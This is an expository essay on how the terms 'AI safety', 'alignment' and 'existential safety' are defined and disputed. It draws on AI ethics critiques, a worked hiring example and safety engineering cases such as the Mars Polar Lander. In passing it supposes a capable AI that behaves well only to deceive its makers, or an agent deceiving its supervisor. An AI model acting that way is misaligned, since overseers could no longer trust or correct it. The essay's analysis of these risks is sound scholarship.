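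For a while, people also distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger objects in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that this grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, although the two fields were almost entirely separate. The distinction also implied that existential risk was far off, which never seemed right to him. Critch, in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, says he spent about five years urging people to replace "long-term AI safety" with "AI x-safety" (x for "existential"). For audiences who don't know the abbreviation, he suggests "large scale risk", which describes how large the stakes are rather than when they arise.

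In 2020 Critch and Krueger thought AI systems were still too limited to threaten humanity's existence. They wrote that work on a present-day safety problem, such as preventing crashes by self-driving cars, could help with "existential safety" if the solution also worked for much more capable systems. A solution that failed on those systems could, in their view, do harm by making people feel safer than they were.

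"Existential safety" covers fewer harms than "AI safety", but it can draw on more kinds of research. Critch and Krueger thought that fairness and accountability, which people often don't count as safety problems, could become matters of survival if AI systems gained influence over the whole world. They also argued that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence, so readers didn't have to settle the argument about superintelligence first. They focused on extinction because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees it would be bad.

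Yudkowsky's word is much blunter, and was in use by March 2023, when MIRI (2023) published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The writer kept the older word in brackets, presumably because readers still needed it. Why Yudkowsky coined the new word is known mainly from other people's accounts. One is Landau-Taylor's explanation. In another, a forum participant quoted him as complaining that "AI safety" now meant short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund and that appealed to the academic left. Another participant replied that people usually called those topics "AI ethics".

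The crude name fits how little Yudkowsky was asking for. In *AGI Ruin*, he explains that by calling alignment lethally difficult, he means that existing techniques can't even keep a machine from killing everyone. He isn't referring to the harder goals of giving it perfect values or proving that it is harmless.

Critics pointed out that even "notkilleveryoneism" was ambiguous. *Response to nostalgebraist* quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who joked that nobody would want to be a "not-notkilleveryoneist" but thought that people who used the word didn't mean what an ordinary person would mean by it. Everyone alive today will die anyway, probably within a hundred years. The response defends the word by saying that it doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Another objection is that the word doesn't describe the fear that an AI system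 could seize control and leave many people alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its prospects.

### Christiano's narrow definition of "alignment"

Christiano tried to give "alignment" the narrow meaning now called intent alignment. In April 2018, he defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared the system to a human assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because he is trying to do what she wants, even though he is mistaken about what that is. An assistant who knew more about her tastes would be more useful but no more aligned.

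The definition doesn't cover locking a dangerous system in a secure box, which "the control problem" had included, or working out what people ought to want. An aligned system could even cause a catastrophe, for example by trying to build an aligned successor and failing. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something. A system's aim can't simply be whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, but people don't spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible.

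Rohin Shah defended the definition because it separates motivation from competence. A system that is trying to help may still make mistakes, but he thought such a system was much less likely to cause human extinction, so researchers could concentrate on motivation first.

The computer engineer Wei Dai thought Christiano's narrow definition of "alignment" hid problems that were just as urgent. A system that sincerely tried to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up, or it might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, such a system is aligned and its failure is one of competence. Dai said that even when the meaning was clear, using the word this way felt like agreeing with Christiano about which problems mattered most. Christiano partly agreed, saying that it was bad to use a definition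 to settle research priorities and that he shouldn't have written that the problems he left out were less urgent.

Dai also argued that MIRI had used "alignment" in a wider sense before Christiano narrowed it, so the wider sense should have priority. Christiano replied that MIRI's 2014 agenda had used the word much as he did. He said that the word was meant to suggest pointing a machine in the right direction, and that Rob Bensinger had recommended it to him in 2017 to replace "AI control". At first Christiano believed that he had used the term before Yudkowsky defined it very broadly. He withdrew this claim when he learned that the page with Yudkowsky's definition was older, but he still denied that the community had ever agreed on the broad meaning.

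Both uses are older than 2018, so coming first doesn't settle which meaning is correct. Christiano's objection that the broad definition excludes nothing is a better argument because it doesn't depend on dates. He added that people who define "alignment" so broadly can't complain when others stretch the word.

### How "alignment" changed after GPT-3

New technology then changed the word's meaning more than either of them had. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that many AI researchers had thought it silly to talk about what a machine wants. The language model GPT-3 made the idea practical. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions, but a clever user could still get it to do useful things. Given a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange" and then ended with "apple", it would probably supply "pomme".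 The model could already translate, but it had no tendency to do so when simply asked.

Techniques from alignment research supplied that tendency and turned such models into products anyone could use. Krueger writes that problems researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI "almost overnight". Researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger distinguishes this from getting it to *want* to do what people want, because a model can behave well for reasons that won't last.

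Krueger thinks the wider use causes several confusions. One is between intent alignment, where a system behaves as its user intended, and value alignment, where it acts in accordance with the user's values. A translation app needs only intent alignment, because its user expects it only to translate the sentence it receives. An agent that guesses what its user would want next and does it without asking needs something closer to value alignment. If its values differ slightly from the user's and it controls something important, the user may be unable to take that control back. When researchers say that a model is "pretty aligned", they often mean only that it does what its users ask. Another writer proposed separate words, "aimability" for getting a system to do what its maker intends and "goalcraft" for choosing good goals, and claimed that almost all technical work on alignment was about aimability.

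A second confusion is between alignment and assurance, which in Krueger's usage means finding out whether a system is trustworthy. He compares training a model to training a dog with treats. The trainer sees the dog do the trick and has to guess what it has learned to want. Krueger says that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model is aligned as far as the company can tell, without convincing proof. The vocabulary of ordinary machine learning research was more precise about this distinction. DeepMind's 2018 scheme gave assurance its own heading, which gave researchers who used the scheme a reason to ask how anyone would know whether a system was trustworthy.

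Krueger points out that no AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, though people also talk as if a system were either aligned or not. He thinks the useful question is how aligned is aligned enough, which nobody can answer yet. The answer must depend partly on what the system controls. Suppose a cleaning robot makes 1,000 decisions a night and its owner would object to one of them. She might put up with this if the worst it could do was throw away a newspaper, but not if it could also unlock the building.

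Krueger has two further worries about the phrase "solving alignment". It suggests that methods that work on current models will work on superintelligence, though a much more intelligent system might behave well only to deceive its makers. It also suggests that nothing else could go wrong, but companies might, for example, align powerful systems with the pursuit of profit, or a small group might use obedient ones to seize power.

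He claims that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. Most do, but treating alignment as all or nothing can also make it look worse. Someone who expects perfection could call every existing model unaligned and overlook the difference between a model that rarely misbehaves and one that often does.

### Whether a narrower word would have done better

The argument about dilution assumes that the broad word drew people away from the original problem, and nobody has shown that it did. A falling share of researchers working on loss of control doesn't prove it. If a field grows from 20 people to 200 while the share working on loss of control falls from half to a tenth, the number working on it doubles from 10 to 20. To prove that the broad word did harm, its critics would have to show that more people would have worked on the problem under a narrower name.

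In the online discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader thought the number of people working on "alignment" had risen about a hundredfold, but that most of the work had been "street-lighting", like looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. He also thought the AI companies' billions had distorted the research, though he wasn't confident that it would have gone well without them. Another participant thought the useful parts of the field had grown a lot in three years. Neither gave a count. The first reader's explanation doesn't depend much on the name, because researchers who prefer tractable problems would probably choose them even if the field were called "existential safety".

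"Notkilleveryoneism" came closest to testing whether a narrow name would catch on. It was hard to mistake for a term about car safety, but it didn't catch on even among people who feared that AI might kill everyone. Its failure doesn't show that every narrow name would fail, because it is also long and faintly comic, and "existential safety" did better. Still, even a supporter of "existential safety" doubted that anyone could cleanly separate technical research on it from other research. He preferred to use the name for the problem and the people who worried about it.

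A name that only insiders accept could isolate a field from people who don't already agree with it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar isolation, though in institutions rather than vocabulary. The AI safety community, it says, built its own system in which researchers could train, get funding and publish without ever leaving its "ideological island". The article warns that people who escape academia's problems this way may be creating new ones.

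Some people who want the large risks taken seriously accept that a term will be diluted if it succeeds. One of them argued that a word for catastrophic risk can't become mainstream until the idea does, and that until then people will either water the word down or ignore it. He expected even "catastrophic risk" to come to mean dozens of deaths rather than millions. He also didn't much mind the old association of "safety" with self-driving cars, because making a car fail extremely rarely is a step towards the reliability that more powerful systems would need.

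Others think "safety" is the better word. A reader who replied to Soares in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and careful deployment. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single system that won't destroy the world, and a word that covers all the layers is an advantage. Another writer, who wasn't an AI researcher, thought "alignment" misled the public by suggesting that engineers should pick a moral theory and build it into a machine. He argued that people instead want to keep control of their future, and that "AI safety" expresses this more plainly.

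But a newcomer can't tell from the word "safety" which dangers the speaker has in mind. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a talk that Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, gave in November 2022, after starting a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities despised each other. His first guess was natural, because "safety" in ordinary English has always covered many kinds of harm, although Krueger could take it as evidence of dilution.

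Krueger himself doesn't think the damage to the term "AI safety" is severe. He reports that people again use it as shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers other concerns, and he finds "alignment" much more confusing. He is more troubled that political opponents have tied "AI safety" to left-wing causes and used this link to dismiss fears about both extinction and unemployment. The link was easier to make because racial and gender bias were among the main targets of early work on language models.

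There is also a technical argument for using one word for both offensive chatbots and extinction. One defender of the broad use reasoned that if engineers can't stop a model from swearing when a user tries to make it swear, they probably can't stop it from doing something catastrophic when a user asks for that. In both cases, the engineers can't control the model. Another participant in the discussion replied that almost everyone in history would agree on whether a machine had killed everyone, but people disagree about what counts as offensive and keep changing their minds. Engineers with good control of a model could therefore still fail to prevent offensive output because nobody had told them clearly what to prevent.

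## The view that "safety" and "value alignment" hide whose interests count

People disagree about what is offensive, so engineers who train a chatbot not to offend have to decide whose judgement it should follow. Many researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies fairness, accountability and the effects of existing systems on people's lives, think the words "safety" and "value alignment" make such decisions hard to see. In their view, speaking of "human values" implies that everyone wants the same things, and people can promise "safety" without saying who is in danger or who put them there. These critics argue that such language makes a political choice about who benefits and who loses out look like a technical problem that engineers can solve on everyone's behalf.

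A person can hold this view and also believe that superintelligence is near, because the objection is about who decides, not what machines will be able to do.

### Whose values a hiring system should follow

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gave the best-known philosophical version of the argument in 2020. He divided alignment into a technical part, how to get values into a system, and a normative part, which values to put in. Solving the technical part doesn't answer the normative question, and designers can't avoid that question, since a system that simply obeys its user already puts the user's wishes ahead of everyone else's. Gabriel also thought the two parts affect each other. For example, a system that learns by maximising a score fits moral theories about maximising something good more easily than theories about rights. He expected people to keep disagreeing about morality,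 so he wanted designers to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the one true moral theory.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose 100 people to interview from 600 men and 400 women. The owner wants employees who will stay, so the system ranks applicants by how likely they are to remain for two years. Its top 100 are 75 men and 25 women, which is 12.5 per cent of the men and 6.25 per cent of the women. The regulator requires the lower rate to be at least four fifths of the higher one, but it is only half. To comply, the company can interview at most 65 men, so ten men lose their places to ten women with lower scores. The men and women affected will disagree about whether the new list is better. Many of the 900 applicants who get no interview would like a reason and a chance to correct mistakes, and changing the list provides neither.

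The owner, the applicants and the regulator could each call their preferred system "aligned with human values". The first version is aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, because it is trying to do what its operator, the owner, wants. Its scores may also be accurate. But if women leave the company sooner because managers treat them badly, an accurate system will penalise female applicants for the managers' behaviour by ranking them lower, and making the system more robust or better calibrated wouldn't help them.

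Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a similar case in which an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons tied to race or gender. He points out that this harm needn't involve a bug or a hacker, so neither ordinary software testing nor security work is sure to catch it. The applicant usually has to prove that the system treated her unfairly, which she can't do without seeing its reasons. He says a company could disclose the system's code and training data, the objectives it gave the system, or the reasons for each decision. In his view, people debating AI safety have hardly discussed any of these, so a company could keep the system's reasons secret and still call it safe. That criticism fits his main target, the government announcements of late 2023, better than AI safety research, where many people try to find out how models reach their decisions.

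### The charge that alignment research improves products

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* asks "which values" and "whose" about the methods companies used to align early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A company starts with a model that can answer questions but may also produce obscenities. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of its answers and pick the one that is more helpful, harmless and honest. The company uses these choices to train a preference model, a reward model of the kind Goodfellow described, and then uses that to improve the first model.

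This procedure can treat many people as if they were one. In the usual formula, the preference model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, and the probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). If judges pick A 60 per cent of the time, the model learns a difference, *a* − *b*, of about 0.41. It learns the same difference whether six judges in ten always pick A and the other four always pick B, or every judge picks A 60 per cent of the time. In the first case a majority has outvoted a large minority, but the scores don't show this, and a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer gives A to everyone.

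OpenAI planned to let people customise ChatGPT's behaviour above a minimal set of guidelines, according to The Gradient. This would help the minority when they use the chatbot themselves, but not the job applicants, because the employer customises the hiring system.

The essay's main charge is that these methods are "almost exactly tailored to build better products". Companies used focus groups to learn what customers like long before they had chatbots. It is also easier to choose values that make a chatbot useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe. And the methods change what a chatbot says more than what the underlying model can do. The essay gives an example in which ChatGPT and Claude, asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy and studious. Two answers are only an anecdote, but they show that a chatbot that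 avoids racial slurs can still repeat stereotypes.

A method can both sell products and prevent harm, as good brakes do for cars. The Gradient accepts that alignment methods may turn out to help with concrete harms, and says only that their commercial value is "a bit too coincidental". Better evidence for the charge would be a list of alignment problems that companies neglected because solving them wouldn't attract customers. The essay notes that many people who fear extinction have similar complaints about the companies' focus on products. Their concern is that this research neglects the problem of losing control, whereas the essay's is that it neglects people outside the company.

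Some critics think better methods would not be enough. Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, argues that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because public debate and democratic institutions should decide which risks and values count. He thinks the idea of alignment presents AI companies as protecting users from rogue machines, when the same companies build systems that may do harm. He also warns against only collecting feedback from a wider range of people. In the hiring example, the company could ask every applicant how much experience should count without asking whether a machine should be judging them.

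### The study of the AI safety community

Critics make a related argument about "safety", but focus more on who uses the word. In November 2023, Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* cited a forthcoming paper's suggestion that "AI safety" might be a community rather than a concept. The article added that in the history of American prisons, calls for "safety" had turned proposals for structural change into administrative projects.

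Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues developed the idea of a community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, which means research based on close observation of a group, and mentions that they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. An announcement of a talk about the project from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, lists the four channels they examined:

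- Online community-building, through web forums and career advice.
- Forecasting, such as predictions of when AI will reach some level of ability.
- Research papers on AI safety.
- Prize competitions.

These channels can reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, follow career advice posted there, and then write papers or enter competitions judged by people from the same forum. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of longtermism, existential risk studies, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debates. Ahmed and colleagues thought that outsiders need to understand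 how this community combines moral convictions with factual claims before they can evaluate those claims.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from the study, since members of the community studied rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group has a lot of influence on policy. If the people who set priorities read the same books and take the same career advice, they may all overlook the same victims. The study explains how people come to share a belief, but that doesn't show the belief is false. It also focuses on one community, so it can't show that AI safety researchers are more insular than their critics.

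A later comparison suggests that safety researchers aren't much more insular than ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. But the camps are less distinct than this implies, because 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed", a label an author could get from a single paper that used terms from both fields.

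### Threats to humanity and threats to particular people

In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and the philosopher Seth Lazar published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For the hiring system, a technical test might check only whether the scores predict who stays, while a sociotechnical study would also examine why women leave, whether recruiters ever overrule the system, and what rejected applicants can do about the decision.

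Lazar and Nelson were not asking engineers to stop. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports that he concluded that setting goals like "safety" requires both deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

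Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made the most widely heard version of the objection on 1 November 2023, in a speech at the American embassy in London. She was due to join the British government's AI safety summit the next day. She first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people often call existential threats (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs: "is that not existential for her?" She asked similar questions about an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father in prison because of a facial recognition error. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

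Bostrom used "existential" to refer to the fate of humanity, while Harris used it to refer to the ruin of one person's life. Her use of the word can't refute a claim about extinction, and she didn't try to refute one. She called the large threats profound and said they demanded global action. Her question does show why a claim that a system is safe should specify for whom. An image generator that makes the photographs the partner asks for does what its user wants and poses no danger to him, even though the photographs can ruin someone else's life.

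### Replies from people who worry about superintelligence

Extinction would kill everyone, so people can try to prevent it without first settling whose values count. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction partly for this reason. The argument holds for extinction itself but less well for the measures people might take to prevent it. If a government let only three companies train the most powerful systems, the danger might fall for everyone, but those companies would gain power over their customers, and some patients might wait longer for a new drug.

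People also disagree about how likely extinction is, and therefore about how much to give up to avoid it. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", according to which work on unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. They don't try to judge whether the argument is right. It rests on the same assumption as Ng's complaint about job losses.

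A second reply is that people need technical control whichever values they choose. If the regulator wins the argument about hiring, engineers must still make the system satisfy the four-fifths rule, even for applications unlike any it has received before. Engineers also complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". The four-fifths rule is precise enough to program, but only because a regulator has already decided what counts as fair. Control also benefits whoever has it, so a hiring system that follows instructions perfectly is better for applicants only if the instructions are good for them.

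AI ethics and AI safety also share methods and problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers. It highlights seven kinds of problem that both fields study, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. A method that reveals what a model relies on could show an auditor that a hiring system marks women down, or a safety researcher that an agent is deceiving its supervisor. Both fields also study distribution shift, although ethics researchers tend to ask whether a system becomes less fair and safety researchers whether it performs worse. The abstracts have grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Part of the recent change may come from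 AI writing tools that make all scientific prose more uniform.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that almost only the ethics papers address, including conflicts between different people's values and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. The overlap is therefore weakest on the questions central to this objection. Their sample leaves out blog posts, where people discuss alignment a great deal, so safety researchers may think about conflicting values more than their papers suggest.

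### Counting all harm prevention as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose a definition that would unite the two fields. They argue that a research project should count as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring would count, and so would research on a superintelligence that resists control. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition but in practice often use a narrower one, limited to catastrophes from future systems. They also reject the idea that AI safety is only a branch of safety engineering.

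Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether using it would reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. On the second, they argue that a community will prevent more harm if it chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, without excluding any in advance. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run the same experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would get credit for safety work.

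Their second argument assumes that people can tell which projects prevent the most harm. Suppose one project is certain to save 100 lives and another slightly lowers the chance that all eight billion people die. Lowering that chance by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average, but lowering it by one in a billion would save only eight. Nobody can measure changes this small, so two funders who both accept the definition could still make opposite choices.

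Under the proposal, research on biased hiring would belong at an AI safety conference. Companies would stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, funders would consider projects that aren't about catastrophe, and governments that wanted advice on safety would hear from experts in both ethics and safety.

People who fear extinction would lose the automatic priority the narrow definition gives them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. They argue against any discipline that deals only with existential risk, whatever its name, so renaming the field wouldn't justify keeping it separate. Critch and Krueger's "existential safety" would become one topic among many.

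AI ethics researchers would join a well-funded field but have to leave part of their subject outside it. *What Is AI Safety?* excludes much work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on transparency as valuable in itself, because that work doesn't mainly aim to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count Gabriel's paper as AI safety, but they add that research often falls outside the field if it questions whether an outcome is harmful or measurable. The field would therefore include a study of how to make the hiring system less biased, but might exclude a study of whether the company has any right to let a machine judge applicants.

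## The view of safety engineers that the word already had a meaning

Many safety engineers see AI safety as only a branch of safety engineering, a view that Harding and Kirk-Giannini rejected. Engineers were making aircraft, railways and nuclear plants safer long before anyone spoke of "AI safety". They had worked out what "safety" meant, how to measure it and who should decide how much risk to accept. In their view, a company that calls an AI product safe without doing this work is taking advantage of trust that other industries earned.

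### Freedom from unacceptable risk

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the dominant definition in industry, under which a system is safe if it doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. No useful machine has zero risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries and depends on where people use the system. A cleaning robot may be safe in an empty office and unsafe on a hospital ward, where patients could trip over it.

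International standards apply this definition. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Companies often use compliance as evidence that they have met their legal duties. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites another international guide that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

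Safety engineers grade protective functions, such as an emergency stop, by "safety integrity level", which limits how often the function may fail when someone needs it. The limit is 1 to 10 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 0.001 to 0.01 per cent at the highest. If people pressed the emergency stop on a company's robots 10,000 times a year, it would fail between 100 and 1,000 times at the lowest level and at most about once at the highest.

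Khlaaf and Myers West say that someone outside the engineering team should choose the limit on acceptable risk. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. But he thought that in a democracy experts should only calculate the risks, and society should decide which ones to take.

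### Reliable parts and a lost spacecraft

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, distinguishes safety from reliability, and this distinction matters most for the reframing. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she rejects the belief that a system is safe if nothing in it fails. Reliability means meeting specified requirements, whereas safety means the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, there has been an accident even though the brakes were reliable.

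Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a sensor that detected contact with the ground, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander didn't tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but according to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the software requirements didn't describe it, so the programmers didn't allow for it. The software probably registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines when it began using the sensor data, at a height of 40 metres. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

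In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson concludes that the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software both met their requirements. The designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

The official investigation complicates the example slightly. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the JPL Special Review Board could not rule out other causes in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), though it had little doubt about this one. It also found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". Leveson's own paper mentions a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals. So whether the software "failed" depends on whether one judges it against that requirement, which it broke, or against the detailed requirements the programmers worked from.

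The board's report contains a warning for safety engineers too. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed ways the mission could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them, though it was weak evidence that the hazard was under control.

Conversely, a machine that often stops itself can be unreliable but safe. Suppose a cleaning robot halts whenever it meets something it can't identify, and so leaves the floor unfinished on 90 nights out of 300. It cleans badly, but it is safe if it harms nobody while stationary. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. It works only if the machine has a safe state to enter when something goes wrong. The Mars Polar Lander had no such state 40 metres above the surface, where switching off its engines made it crash.

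Greater reliability can increase the danger. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressurised tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it does more damage. Suppose an ordinary tank bursts once in 10 years and injures one person, while a stronger one bursts once in 50 years and injures ten. The stronger tank is five times as reliable, but the average number of injuries doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 a year.

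A little probability makes clear what "safe because reliable" would need to be true. Let *F* mean that a system breaks its requirements, and *H* that it causes harm. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *F*) + P(*H* and not *F*).

Making the system more reliable reduces P(*F*) and so limits the harm from failures, but it does not reduce the harm from a system that meets every requirement. If P(*F*) is 0.001 and P(*H* and not *F*) is 0.01, engineers could remove every failure and the chance of harm would still be about 0.01. A reliable system is therefore safe only if its requirements rule out unacceptable harm, people use it in the conditions those requirements assume, and any remaining failures are rare or mild enough to accept. Nobody writes down most of the requirements for software that learns from examples.

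Safety engineers had already warned against equating safety with reliability, which is awkward for people who presented AI safety as reliability. Leveson's objection is also close to Russell's story of the genie, since in both a system does what its designers specified and the specification is wrong. The criticism applies to the label more than to the best of the research. Russell and his co-authors distinguished building a system right from building the right system, and DeepMind's scheme put specification and robustness under separate headings. But someone who saw only the title "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" could easily have missed the distinction.

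### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, describe what has happened to "safety" as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening in meaning of words about harm. A word creeps horizontally when it spreads to new kinds of thing, and vertically when it spreads to milder cases. "Bullying" used to mean repeated and deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. It crept horizontally when people applied it to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically when they applied it to single or unintended acts.

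Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and vertically to cover everyday mental wellbeing. Engineers already counted trauma as a harm and worried about cockpit displays so crowded that pilots lost concentration. They didn't usually count the loneliness of someone who depends on a chatbot, or the distress that offensive language causes, which some researchers now include in safety tests.

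For Fearnley and Habli, "safety" covered car crashes from the start, and both bias and existential risk were added later. Their account conflicts with the complaint that worries about bias and car crashes diluted a word that belonged to existential risk. Although killing everyone is plainly harm to human health, they call existential risk new because it also includes people losing control of their future, which no traditional safety assessment covers.

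The starting point is open to question. Leveson's definition already covers the loss of money, information or a mission, so engineers were widening the word themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who worried about superintelligence, took the word from ordinary English rather than stretching the meaning in IEC 61508, and the two uses came into contact later. Fearnley and Habli support their history with well-chosen quotations rather than counts, so it shows the range of current meanings but not how common each one is.

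They don't take a position on whether the widening is good overall, but they see two benefits. People who assess risk have to consider how different harms interact, and what a developer gives up when reducing one harm increases another. A developer also can no longer just say "safe" and must specify which harms the claim covers.

Using "safety" so broadly has caused quarrels within the field and made the subject too large for anyone to manage. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency responsible for preventing injuries at work also had to deal with discrimination and redundancies. Fearnley and Habli add that the focus on existential risk troubles some people who work on safe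 AI but don't want to be associated with movements such as longtermism. A vague word also makes it easier for a company to present a generally more capable model as a safer one.

*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond based on a January 2023 workshop, shows how many meanings "safe" can have when it is left vague. An AI system might count as safe because it harms nobody, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or might one day do less harm. A self-driving car that killed people half as often as human drivers would fail the first of these tests and pass the others. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where a safe aircraft reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and doesn't damage the environment. But Leveson would call reaching the destination a matter of reliability, because a pilot who diverts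 to avoid a storm is being safe without reaching it.

### "Concrete Problems" and real accidents

Engineers learn much about safety by investigating accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper, compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real-world failures.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software hadn't recognised her as a pedestrian, and the operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the official investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver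 could have overridden the system at any time. The investigators found that he had relied on it too much and the car didn't monitor drivers' attention well.

Both cars, then, had a human safeguard in name only. "Concrete Problems" discussed how a machine might explore without doing damage, while Raji and Dobbe asked why a company was testing unfinished machines on public roads and why nobody made sure the safeguard worked. Better vision software might still have saved both lives. A safety engineer would want both that software and an attentive driver, so that a single mistake would not kill someone.

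Raji and Dobbe's example of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize. This contest to improve the company's film recommendations led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. In "Concrete Problems", a side effect is something the designer didn't want, like a broken vase, but Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it. They also point to harm that occurs before a system makes any decision, such as poor pay for the workers who label its training data.

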